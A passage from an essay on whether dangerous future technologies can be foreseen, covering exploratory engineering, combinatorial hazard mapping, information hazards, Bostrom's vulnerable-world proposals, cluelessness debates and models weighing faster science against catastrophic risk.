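Rearranging this gives m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/v). A flight to the Moon's surface and back requires speed changes totalling about 18 kilometres a second, assuming the crew use the Earth's atmosphere to slow down at the end. If the exhaust leaves at 2 kilometres a second, each tonne that comes home requires at least 8,100 tonnes at launch. The figure falls to about 400 tonnes at 3 kilometres a second, and to about 55 tonnes at 4.5, near the limit for chemical fuels.

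The equation holds however the engine works, so nobody needed a design to see that the journey was physically possible and that faster exhaust would make it far easier. It was harder to tell whether anyone could build such a rocket. The society sketched one that burned solid fuel, and after the war it updated the study with what people had learned from the German V-2, which burned liquid fuel. The society had foreseen that people could reach the Moon, and roughly what it would take, but not the design of the Apollo spacecraft, which looked quite different from its sketch.

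Sandberg also praises Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which analyses machines with parts the size of molecules, such as gears made of diamond. Drexler chose diamond because its behaviour is easy to calculate, and did not claim that engineers would build the machines this way. Proteins might have been more practical, but they were too hard to simulate at the time. A map that relies on this method will therefore show most detail where calculation is easy, but dangers may lie elsewhere, for example in an imported moth whose diet ecologists have no equation to predict.

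Drexler had already used similar reasoning to identify a danger. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control and destroy living things. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need such machines, so engineers could avoid the danger by choosing another design. The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that Drexler's machines could work. Smalley and Drexler argued in public without settling the matter, and nobody has yet built such a machine. According to doc.surf's *Exploratory engineering*, some critics dismiss this kind of work as "armchair speculation" because nobody can run experiments on a device that can't be made.

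One sound design proves that a technology is possible, but failing to find a design proves very little. An exploratory engineer can therefore identify a danger, but can rarely show that an area of technology is safe unless a law of nature rules out every dangerous technology in it. People who use these findings will have to remember that many areas with no known dangers have simply not been explored.

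Ćirković counts the Polish writer Stanisław Lem among the forerunners of exploratory engineering. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem discussed technologies that did not exist and had to invent names for them. The Nautilus article *The Book No One Read* (2014) lists several, including "phantomatics" for virtual reality, "molectronics" for molecular nanotechnology and "ariadnology" for something like what search engines do. Lee Billings, the journalist who wrote the article, read parts of Lem's book while attending a technology conference in 2007 and found that it covered most of the same subjects as the conference.

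Lem seems to have foreseen several kinds of technology decades ahead, though Billings could recognise them only with hindsight. Lem did not expect invention to follow a plan, so his view is closer to Bostrom's urn than to Ćirković's map. He thought that a society that muddled through would take a random path, because it would be too busy with each new success to notice better opportunities.

### Counting the combinations

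Some dangers arise only when people combine technologies. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples of n technologies, so a map of 1,000 component technologies has 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. If an expert needs an hour to judge each combination and works 2,000 hours a year, fifty experts could judge all the pairs in five years, but a thousand experts would need 83 years to judge all the triples.

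Sorting technologies by kind of hazard would shorten the search. Perhaps only 50 of the 1,000 can do great harm, for example by releasing a lot of energy or spreading on their own, and every dangerous combination includes at least one of them. Alternatively, the experts could divide all 1,000 into 20 groups of 50, each with its own kind of hazard, and examine only combinations within a group.

| Combinations examined | Pairs | Triples | Years of work for the triples |
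|---|---|---|---|
| All | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 83,000 |
| At least one of the 50 most hazardous | 48,725 | 23,722,100 | 12,000 |
| Within one of 20 groups | 24,500 | 392,000 | 200 |

Requiring each triple to include a very hazardous technology reduces the number of triples only sevenfold. Considering only triples within a single group reduces it more than four hundredfold, but the experts then miss every danger that comes from combining technologies from different groups, and these are probably the dangers that people overlook anyway. Both methods also require the experts to recognise hazardous technologies, but experts in 1930 would have classed CFCs among the safest refrigerants.

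It may be better to start with a disaster and work back to the technologies that could cause it. Safety engineers drawing a fault tree start from an accident, such as a reactor losing its cooling water, and ask what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes. Someone mapping future technologies could do the same with a worldwide failure of harvests. The list of disasters that could ruin a civilization is much shorter than the list of technologies, so this looks like the most promising way to narrow the search. It works only for disasters that somebody can already describe, as Popper's argument would lead us to expect.

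Computers could do some of this mapping. Ćirković suggests methods in which analysts score each option on several criteria, allow for imprecise scores and combine them into a ranking. He expects such computing-heavy forecasts to become more important as artificial intelligence improves. But analysts can rank only the options they have listed, and they may have missed the most important dangers.

People haven't fully mapped even the technologies they already use. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Sandberg describes a fire in the 1990s at a Japanese company that made a resin for fixing microchips into their plastic cases. Chip prices shot up, and people realised only then how heavily the industry depended on one factory. Researchers could test Ćirković's proposal cheaply by mapping today's dependencies and checking whether the map predicts the effects of the next such accident.

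Sandberg also thinks that tech trees in games are misleading, because they show only the route that people on Earth happened to take. If manganese had been more common, he suggests, people might have found it easier to make clear glass, and lenses might have appeared earlier and in many more inventions. A dangerous technology could likewise have several routes to it, and governments that blocked the familiar one might leave a cheaper one open. A map of possible technologies may also never be complete. Sandberg recalls that Toby Ord thought it likely that humanity would run out of fundamentally new technologies before it met aliens, while the computer scientist Peter Eckersley thought people could go on combining old ones more or less forever.

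Nielsen adds that the danger of a technology depends on what else people have. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building regulations. Whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. The same ball may therefore be black in one century and grey in another, so a complete map would have to rate sets of technologies. If each of 1,000 technologies may be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, a number with 302 digits. Most of these sets could never occur, because people need some technologies to develop others, but too many would remain to check one by one.

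### Lions and lambs

John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, thought that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together everywhere that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" (*Can We Survive Technology?*, 1955, quoted in Clancy (2024), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). He pointed out that governments had struggled to keep secret military science apart from open science, and had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade. In the long run, he thought, people could hold back a harmful technology only by ending all technological progress.

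This is mainly an objection to acting on the map. Someone can know that a nuclear reactor produces both electricity and material for bombs, yet be unable to get one without the other. But the objection also applies to drawing the map, which is harder because very few balls will be simply black or white.

Von Neumann was probably too pessimistic about some technologies. Governments phased out CFCs without giving up refrigerators, because manufacturers could switch to other compounds. The difficulty of avoiding a danger seems to depend on how much other technology relies on the same research. People can often do without a particular product, but a ban on nuclear physics in 1930 would have prevented medical isotopes and reactors as well as bombs. The earlier a warning comes, the more harmless research people may have to give up to act on it.

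Clancy also doubts that von Neumann's conclusion still holds. Von Neumann seems to have thought that a separation could last several years. If artificial intelligence might soon transform society, a delay that long could be valuable because it would give people time to develop protection first.

Dangers that work through society, which Ćirković's imagined critic raised, may not appear on a map of devices. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to include ideologies, institutions and concepts, and he thinks any of these could be a black ball. One of his scenarios is a mob that kills everyone who refuses to join it and so keeps growing. Whether such a mob can form, and whether a state can stop it, may depend on technologies that look harmless when examined on their own, such as new ways for strangers to organise.

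Schroeder's imaginary database includes the politics of each invention, but nobody knows how to compile one. Nuclear power shows how difficult it would be. Sandberg explains that reactors work better when they are large, and that governments controlled them tightly because they were useful for making weapons. In his view, this locked the industry into a few very expensive designs. Ćirković blames bad political decisions for the lack of cheap nuclear power, and says that a forecast that fails for such reasons isn't comparable to a mistaken claim that something is impossible. That may be fair to the engineers who made the forecast, but a map of dangers has to allow for bad political decisions because they are among the ways a technology does harm.

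### The experts who would draw the map

Ćirković's list of failed impossibility claims is a good reason not to give up on mapping too soon, but it is also a list of experts misjudging technology. Orville Wright ruled out a flight from New York to Paris, and von Neumann decided that computers had reached their limits, though each knew more about the technology in question than almost anyone. In the car analogy they were the mechanics, and Ćirković's map would depend on people like them.

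In the commonly quoted version of his remark, Wright reasoned that no known motor could run for four days without stopping. He treated this practical limit as permanent. Exploratory engineering might have prevented the mistake, because it involves working out what any motor could do rather than what the motors of the day could do. The commonly quoted version of von Neumann's remark includes a warning that such statements tend to sound silly after five years.

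Experts have also dismissed dangers. Nielsen quotes Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, on the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and had long experience with naval weapons. But his knowledge of explosives came from chemical ones, and it was of very little use for understanding nuclear fission. Nielsen suspects that people's views about future dangers depend heavily on their training. Economists and physicists, for example, have very different intuitions about what surprises nature may hold.

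Mapmakers could reduce this problem by bringing different experts together. Sandberg describes a workshop in Oxford, around 2008, on whether anyone could scan a brain and run it as software. A neuroscientist calculated how much data the scan would produce and said the project was impossible because nobody could store that much. All three computer scientists at the table immediately stood up and shouted that they could compress the data. In a neuroscience department, the objection might have gone unanswered for years.

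Experts sometimes err in the other direction, as Kahn and Wiener did with their confident list for the year 2000. Ćirković cites the forecaster Roy Amara's law that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. He thinks the long-run effects come largely from different branches of technology reinforcing each other, and hopes a map would make this easier to see. If Amara's law also applies to dangers, mapmakers may raise the alarm too early, and people may stop listening before the danger becomes serious.

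Experts who agree on where a danger lies may still disagree about its size. Clancy studied a forecasting tournament in which specialists and people with good forecasting records spent dozens of hours debating the risks to humanity. Both groups expected the danger from engineered pathogens to grow, but he calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the other group's.

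Von Neumann judged dangers much better than he judged computers. In his 1955 essay, he mainly argued that new technologies act over larger and larger areas, so their misuse in one country increasingly threatens all the others. Clancy calls the essay prescient. Von Neumann identified a kind of danger without specifying which technologies would cause it, and people who try to map future technologies may do best at this level of detail.

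### The map as a hazard

If the map showed how to reach a black ball, it would help anyone who wanted one. Bostrom calls this sort of problem an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, for instance because somebody could use it to cause harm.

His imaginary Szilard has discovered that anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and he faces the mapmaker's dilemma. Other physicists have little reason to stop publishing related work unless he explains the danger, but explaining it would show more people how to make the bomb. A government ban would not solve the problem, because physicists would wonder what the ban was for and some would work it out.

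Keeping the map secret becomes harder as more people work on it. If each of n people has an independent chance p of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, this is about 10 per cent for ten people, 87 per cent for 200 and nearly 100 per cent for a thousand. Examining millions of combinations would take a great many people. The organisers could show each group only part of the map, but then nobody would see the dangers that span more than one part.

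People who publish dangerous information may mean no harm. Bostrom mentions *The Progressive*, an American magazine that decided in the late 1970s to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy went to court to stop it. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy protected the people who made the weapons from public scrutiny. Others argue that openness lets more people work on defences. This argument is good when a defence is possible and comes quickly, but poor when attack is much easier than defence.

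Naming a danger may sometimes be enough to help bring it about. Nielsen compares this to folk stories in which people summon a demon by saying its true name. He thinks early warnings about artificial intelligence inspired several ambitious people to found what became the leading AI companies. Wells's novel about atomic bombs may have had a similar effect, since it helped inspire Szilard.

This is another reason to keep the map rough. A funding agency may need to know only that a field of research could make mass murder easier, and that warning is of little use to a murderer. But such a general warning may not persuade a scientist whose career is at stake, who will reasonably ask for details.

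### Recipes for ruin

The value of a map depends partly on whether there are any black balls to find. Nielsen asks whether there could be "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, easy-to-follow recipes that are almost impossible to control and could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage. He expected some people to think such recipes were possible and others, the optimists, to disagree. He also found a third group, who would rather not discuss the question. He says that in practice they side with the optimists without having to give an argument.

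One argument for optimism is that if catastrophe were easy to cause, it would already have happened by accident. People have used this argument against the possibility of ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. If water could easily take such a form, it would have done so by now, and nobody would be alive.

Nielsen objects that random trial covers the possibilities extremely slowly. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years are enough to try only a tiny fraction, but someone who understands water well can go straight to the promising arrangements. A combination lock with twelve ten-digit dials is similar. A thief who tries one random combination a second will take more than 30,000 years on average to open it, but will need at most 120 attempts if they can feel each dial click into place.

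The argument from accidents is stronger when essentially the same event has already happened in nature. Some physicists worried that a particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Others replied that cosmic rays, some with more energy than any accelerator can produce, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Bostrom agrees that the risk appears negligible, but adds that the analysis could contain a hidden mistake, as the Castle Bravo calculation did. The same reasoning can't reassure us about a recipe that requires a precise sequence of steps, because those steps may never have happened by chance.

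Nielsen uses an imagined planet to show that a recipe for ruin could exist without anyone suspecting it. The planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, which a thin coating keeps from reacting. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so anyone who managed to ignite the sand might set fire to most of the planet. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry.

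The inhabitants could in principle discover this danger in time. Once they understood how magnesium reacts, a chemist could calculate what would happen without striking a spark, much as the physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But everyone else would learn from the same calculation how to burn the planet. The inhabitants would also have had no reason to suspect that their sand was dangerous before they knew this chemistry.

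Nielsen sees no ordinary experiment on Earth that would settle whether recipes for ruin exist. Failing to find a recipe shows little, because people have explored only a tiny part of what is possible. Finding one would prove that such recipes exist, but not that somebody was almost bound to use it. For now, people can only judge how plausible the idea is from what they already know. Nielsen thinks fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons should count in its favour, because all were probably hard to imagine beforehand. He admits that, as a scientist, he is strongly tempted to prove the point by finding a recipe, but he thinks scientists should resist.

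## What humility about the future implies for action

People have to decide what to do about new technologies before anyone can tell them whether recipes for ruin exist. Writers including Bostrom and Cowen use this same ignorance to argue for opposite policies. Deutsch wants people to make progress quickly and become good at fixing mistakes. Some people want inventors to prove that a technology is safe before releasing it, while others think that whoever wants to restrict it should prove that it is dangerous. Ignorance alone can't support all of these policies, so each must depend on some further assumption.

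### Correcting errors

Horgan reports in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that Deutsch uses "optimism" to mean the proposition that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, which people can gain through reason and science. He isn't forecasting that things will go well. Deutsch expects disasters, but he thinks listing them in advance would be prophecy. He therefore wants institutions that can correct mistakes and recover from disasters, whatever these turn out to be.

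Aviation shows how well learning from accidents can work. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, killing 56 people. British investigators put another Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate repeated flights, until the metal cracked. The makers had not expected the cabin to wear out so soon, and designers of later airliners avoided the fault. Two accidents were enough to reveal the problem, and they left the industry able to fix it.

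Error correction works less well for a harm that takes thirty years to appear, as mesothelioma does, and not at all for one that kills everybody. Deutsch thinks slowing down doesn't solve this, because someone who plays Russian roulette will still die eventually, even if they pull the trigger less often.

That is true if every pull is equally dangerous. A civilization that runs a 10 per cent risk of destruction each year has a chance of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, of lasting fifty years. But if the risk halves every year, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, its chance of lasting for ever is about 81 per cent. Deutsch believes that new knowledge brings the risk down, but his argument for speed works only if protective knowledge stays ahead of dangerous knowledge. He expects it to, because he thinks well-meaning people make faster progress than malicious ones. They probably do, but an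 attacker may need to succeed only once.

Deutsch debated these questions with the astrophysicist Martin Rees in 2015, and RSA's *David Deutsch on Optimism* (2015) is an excerpt from that event. According to organism.earth's *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, and warned of catastrophic risks. Someone with his view can agree that knowledge could solve our problems and still doubt that people will use it in time. The decades of delay over asbestos support this doubt. Deutsch could reply that governments lacked the political knowledge to act sooner. But if every failure counts as a lack of knowledge, it is hard to see what could count against his claim.

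Recovery also requires some foresight. A country that stores a year's food could survive a volcanic winter, a nuclear war or a new crop disease without predicting which would come. But someone must first foresee the kind of harm, in this case failed harvests.

### Standing safeguards

Bostrom wants safeguards in place before a black ball comes into view. He is sceptical that the necessary controls could be set up afterwards, and cites the Cold War. Both superpowers lived in fear of annihilation and could have greatly reduced the danger by scrapping most of their nuclear weapons, which would also have saved them more than ten trillion dollars. Yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would also take many years to build, and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning.

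He illustrates what intense surveillance could look like with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officials can look at the pictures and send the police. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output.

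Bostrom shows that one milder measure, reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, is much less effective than it sounds when nobody knows how many such people it would take. Suppose that a technology will destroy civilization if at least N people want to use it that way. Bostrom suggests treating each tenfold range for N as about equally likely, so that N is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000. If R people want destruction, halving their number helps only if N lies between R/2 and R, so it reduces the risk by a fraction of about log 2/log R. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which makes at least 8,000 people worldwide. Persuading 4,000 of 8,000 to give up would reduce the risk by only about 8 per cent, and Bostrom's own rough figure is 5 or 10 per cent.

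He suggests that states might build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would make tyranny easier, because a later government would only have to switch it on. He therefore claims only to have found one reason for stronger policing and global governance, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the urn contains a black ball. He would start with smaller steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

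In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok assumes that the urn contains black balls and still rejects the panopticon. He thinks it would probably do more harm than good even if survival were all that mattered. A state that could watch everybody might have little reason to prevent a pandemic, since it could stay rich and powerful without doing so, and it might even start one to keep its position. Tabarrok compares this with farm subsidies, which economists have known for centuries to be wasteful. Almost every country still pays them because a small, politically active group benefits. So even a government that knew exactly which technologies were dangerous could make things worse.

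If Tabarrok is right, Bostrom loses even his limited reason for surveillance. But Tabarrok also relies on a prediction about how future states will behave. He has better evidence for it than anyone has for a black ball, since many governments have abused their powers. It is less clear that a state would neglect a threat that would presumably kill its rulers along with everyone else.

Tabarrok also argues that vaccines or protective equipment could make surveillance unnecessary if they were cheap enough compared with the attack. Bostrom can accept this, because a technology that cheap defences could stop would not destroy civilization by default and so would not be a black ball. Their disagreement here is about which technologies are possible.

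Tabarrok would rather leave most decisions about technology to individuals, because they compete and make different choices, which limits the damage from any one mistake. This is a good way to look for a vaccine, because only one of a hundred independent laboratories has to succeed, but a bad way to prevent the release of a plague, because every laboratory has to avoid releasing one.

### Who has to prove what

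Two well-known principles are meant to settle such questions by assigning the burden of proof. One is the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a mild form of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They had already acted in this spirit in 1987, when they agreed to restrict CFCs before scientists had established what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica. But this version applies only once somebody has identified a threat, so it gives no guidance about dangers nobody has thought of.

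A stronger version of the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. For example, people may die from a new vaccine's side effects if regulators approve it, or from the disease if they don't.

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He thinks the freedom to innovate is so valuable that people who want to restrict a technology should have to justify the restriction. In his view, they should also count the benefits everyone would lose and give more weight to well-established dangers than to hypothetical ones.

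If technological dangers were unforeseeable, nobody could prove that a new technology was safe or that it was dangerous. Strict precaution would then forbid every new technology, while a strict proactionary rule would permit them all. Since both sides would be equally ignorant, the choice between these rules would have to depend on how much people would lose by being wrong in each direction.

### Choosing the order

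Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is less drastic than either rule. It recommends slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speeding up protective ones. One of his examples is enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bomb material easier to produce. He would rather see faster progress on detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes.

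The principle applies even if somebody will eventually develop every possible technology, because the order still matters. Suppose a new virus could spread worldwide two years after its invention, while a defence takes ten years to reach everyone. The defence must then be invented at least eight years before the virus. If both were invented at once, as might happen with very fast progress, people would be exposed for eight years.

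Differential development requires less foresight than a full technology map does. People need only a rough idea of which technologies are more dangerous than others, and they don't need to know when each will arrive. But if they can't tell at all which are more dangerous, they will slow useful inventions as often as harmful ones. Bostrom also warns that the principle can't solve a lasting problem, such as a weapon against which no adequate defence is possible.

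### How accurate foresight must be

A simple calculation shows how much foresight people need to gain anything by acting on it. Suppose a share p of new technologies is dangerous. Each safe technology yields a benefit B, and each dangerous one does harm L. Adopting them all gives an average net benefit of (1 − p)B − pL per technology.

Alternatively, people could spend c on assessing each technology and reject the ones that the assessment flags. If the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the average gain over adopting everything is:

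p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c

The first term is the harm that people avoid. The second is the benefit they lose by rejecting safe technologies.

If 1 per cent of technologies are dangerous, B is 10 and L is 500, the gain is 5d − 9.9f − c. Even if c is zero, screening produces a gain only if the detection rate d is more than about twice the false-alarm rate f. Someone who is totally blind flags dangerous and safe technologies equally often, so d equals f and the gain is −4.9f − c, which is a loss whenever they flag anything. In this example, some ability to tell dangerous technologies from safe ones is necessary for screening to help, but it isn't sufficient. An assessment that flags 30 per cent of dangerous technologies and 20 per cent of safe ones is informative, but using it loses 0.48 per technology even if c is zero.

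The answer changes if dangerous technologies are worse. The table gives the average result per technology before costs, first for L = 500 and then for L = 2,000.

| Policy | L = 500 | L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything | 4.9 | −10.1 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 |
| Reject half at random | 2.45 | −5.05 |
| Weak assessment (d = 0.3, f = 0.2) | 4.42 | −6.08 |
| Better assessment (d = 0.6, f = 0.1) | 6.91 | 0.91 |

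People who can't tell dangerous technologies from safe ones should adopt everything if L is below 990 and reject everything if it is above, as when L is 2,000. Equally ignorant people can therefore reasonably support opposite policies. Cowen's advice to take the plunge requires the losses to be fairly small or rare, while a general ban requires them to be large or common.

The better assessment is the best policy in both columns, as long as it doesn't cost too much. It prevents harm when L is 500, and when L is 2,000 it lets people keep benefits they would otherwise have given up. Foresight is therefore useful to both cautious and bold people.

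The calculation assumes that rejecting a technology prevents its use, but another country or company may adopt it anyway. If only half of all rejections hold, the gain before costs is halved. L must also include every later benefit that people lose if civilization ends. Nobody has measured d or f for inventions far in the future.

### When nobody can estimate the odds

The example becomes harder to use if people don't know p or L either. One response is that unknown harms and benefits cancel out, so people can ignore both. In the example, this would mean that L is exactly 990, a precise claim that is hard to justify for someone who claims to know nothing.

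Philosophers have discussed a general form of this problem since James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the theory that people should judge actions by their consequences. As Dorsey (2012) explains in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Lenman argued that a large share of the consequences of our actions are wholly unknowable, so we have no clue how good those actions are. In one of Lenman's examples, a bandit in ancient Germany spares the life of a woman, and Hitler is her descendant a hundred generations later.

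The usual reply is that such distant effects are as likely to be good as bad. Saving a stranger's life might lead to a genocide thousands of years from now, but it might equally prevent one. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can independently justify the assumption that unforeseeable effects cancel out, but argues that people can't make rational decisions of any sort without that assumption.

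Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, accepts this reply only for what she calls simple cases, such as the bandit's, where nobody has any reason to expect one outcome more than its opposite. In complex cases, there are some reasons to think that one action will have better long-term effects than another, other reasons to think it will have worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Decisions about technology usually look complex. A cheaper way to make DNA would help people develop vaccines but also build viruses, and these effects don't obviously cancel out. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects Greaves's distinction and thinks cluelessness is a bigger problem than she allows.

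In a complex case, a person may be able to give only a range of estimates. Suppose L is still 500, but p could be anything from 0.5 to 3 per cent. Adopting everything then gives an average result ranging from 7.45 to −5.3, while rejecting everything gives 0. Neither policy is better across the whole range, and choosing the midpoint would be arbitrary if nothing in the evidence favours it.

The better assessment from the table gives between 7.96 and 2.73 over the same range. At every value of p, it is better than both adopting everything and rejecting everything, as long as making the assessment lowers the result by less than about 0.5. People can therefore sometimes make a good decision without knowing how common dangerous technologies are, if they have a reasonably accurate way to recognise them.

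DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, thinks that the problem goes much deeper. He is concerned with people who want to do the most good for everyone, anywhere and at any time. These people also face outcomes that have never occurred to them, and he argues that this unawareness prevents them from comparing any two strategies. DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, also called *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

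1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
2. If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason.
3. They do understand the consequences that coarsely, whatever actions they compare.

Impartial concern for everyone therefore gives people no reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni rejects the idea that the unknown consequences cancel out. Discovering a new consequence should change what people expect from those still undiscovered, and he sees no reason why the changes should balance exactly. People can still have other reasons to act, such as reasons to be honest or compassionate, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

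One objection is that people often cope with outcomes they haven't thought of. Parents choose schools and doctors choose treatments without a complete list of what might happen. DiGiovanni replies that people understand these situations well enough, whereas a comparison of effects across the whole future depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The argument is therefore weaker against somebody who only wants to avoid a catastrophe this century. That person can concentrate on dangers such as epidemics, about which much is already known.

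*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects to DiGiovanni's argument in much the same way that critics object to the unforeseeability claim. A question may be very difficult without being impossible to answer, and people can't know that investigation will fail until they have investigated. This is a fair warning against treating cluelessness as permanent. But DiGiovanni's third premise is about what people understand now, and he encourages research on which forecasting methods keep working as people discover more unexpected considerations. He can accept that better knowledge might help and still deny that anyone has enough today. The dispute was still going on in August 2026, when several writers posted replies to him for *Cluelessness critiques week*.

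### Weighing science against its dangers

Other researchers think rough estimates are better than none. Clancy tries to work out whether faster science would do more good than harm if biology soon allows many more people to create deadly viruses. Faster science brings new medicines and higher incomes sooner, but also brings forward what he calls the "time of perils".

He first estimates the benefits. In his preferred model, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then calculates how deadly the new dangers would have to be to outweigh these benefits. If the dangers can't end civilization, the benefits are larger as long as the dangers kill less than about 0.15 per cent of the population each year, or some 12 million people today. The forecasts he uses are much lower.

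These come from the forecasting tournament that he studied, which had 170 participants. Each group gave a median probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of all people within a five-year period:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with good forecasting records | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply about twenty times as many deaths a year as the other group's. Even so, he finds that ordinary disasters are too small to outweigh the benefits of science. The case for faster science becomes much weaker once he includes the possible end of civilization. With the specialists' forecasts, one version of his model implies that people should not speed up science if they value the future at more than 100 years of life at today's standard. With the other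 group's forecasts, they would have to value the distant future far more highly to reach the same conclusion.

Clancy leans towards the less worried group, but he admits there is little evidence about how bad uninvented technologies will be or how much the long-run future is worth. Deutsch would call such forecasts prophecy. Even a reader who shares Deutsch's doubts can learn from the model that the decision depends mostly on the small chance of a disaster that ends civilization. Research into that chance is therefore worth more than better estimates of the smaller dangers.

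A danger may also be temporary. The specialists' figures imply a risk of roughly 0.36 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050, but only about 0.05 per cent for the rest of the century. If the risk does fall like this, and faster science makes it fall sooner, people might be safer hurrying through the dangerous period than lingering in it. Clancy describes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner that supports this in some circumstances. In the model, people spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more. Faster growth increases the danger each year but may reduce the number of dangerous years. The argument fails if people don't spend their new wealth on the right protection, which they can hardly do without some idea of what threatens them.

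### Preparing without a forecast

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people should prepare for dangers nobody has identified yet. They expect artificial intelligence to take over much of research and produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their list of resulting dangers includes new weapons, attempts to seize power, and technologies that nobody has "concretely anticipated".

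Their main concern is that people would not speed up along with the technology. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, but at ten times the speed it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about twenty minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

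This is a serious problem for a policy of correcting errors as they appear. Investigators took months to find the fault in the Comet, and governments took thirteen years to agree to restrict CFCs after Molina and Rowland's warning. Institutions that learn at this pace would fall far behind if several such problems arose every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend making institutions quicker and more competent in advance, for example by building AI tools that help people make decisions and removing rules that would prevent governments from using them. They don't conclude that people must predict each problem.

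They also argue that some opportunities will disappear early. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows which will come out ahead, but the winner would have much less reason to agree afterwards. In this case ignorance helps people prepare, because any country might turn out to need the agreement's protection.

General preparations still depend on assumptions about which dangers matter most. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and chip manufacturing across democratic countries, so that no single group can control advanced AI. This would help if the greatest danger is that somebody seizes power, but it could make matters worse if the greatest danger is a technology that nobody should develop at all, because more countries would have to agree to stop.
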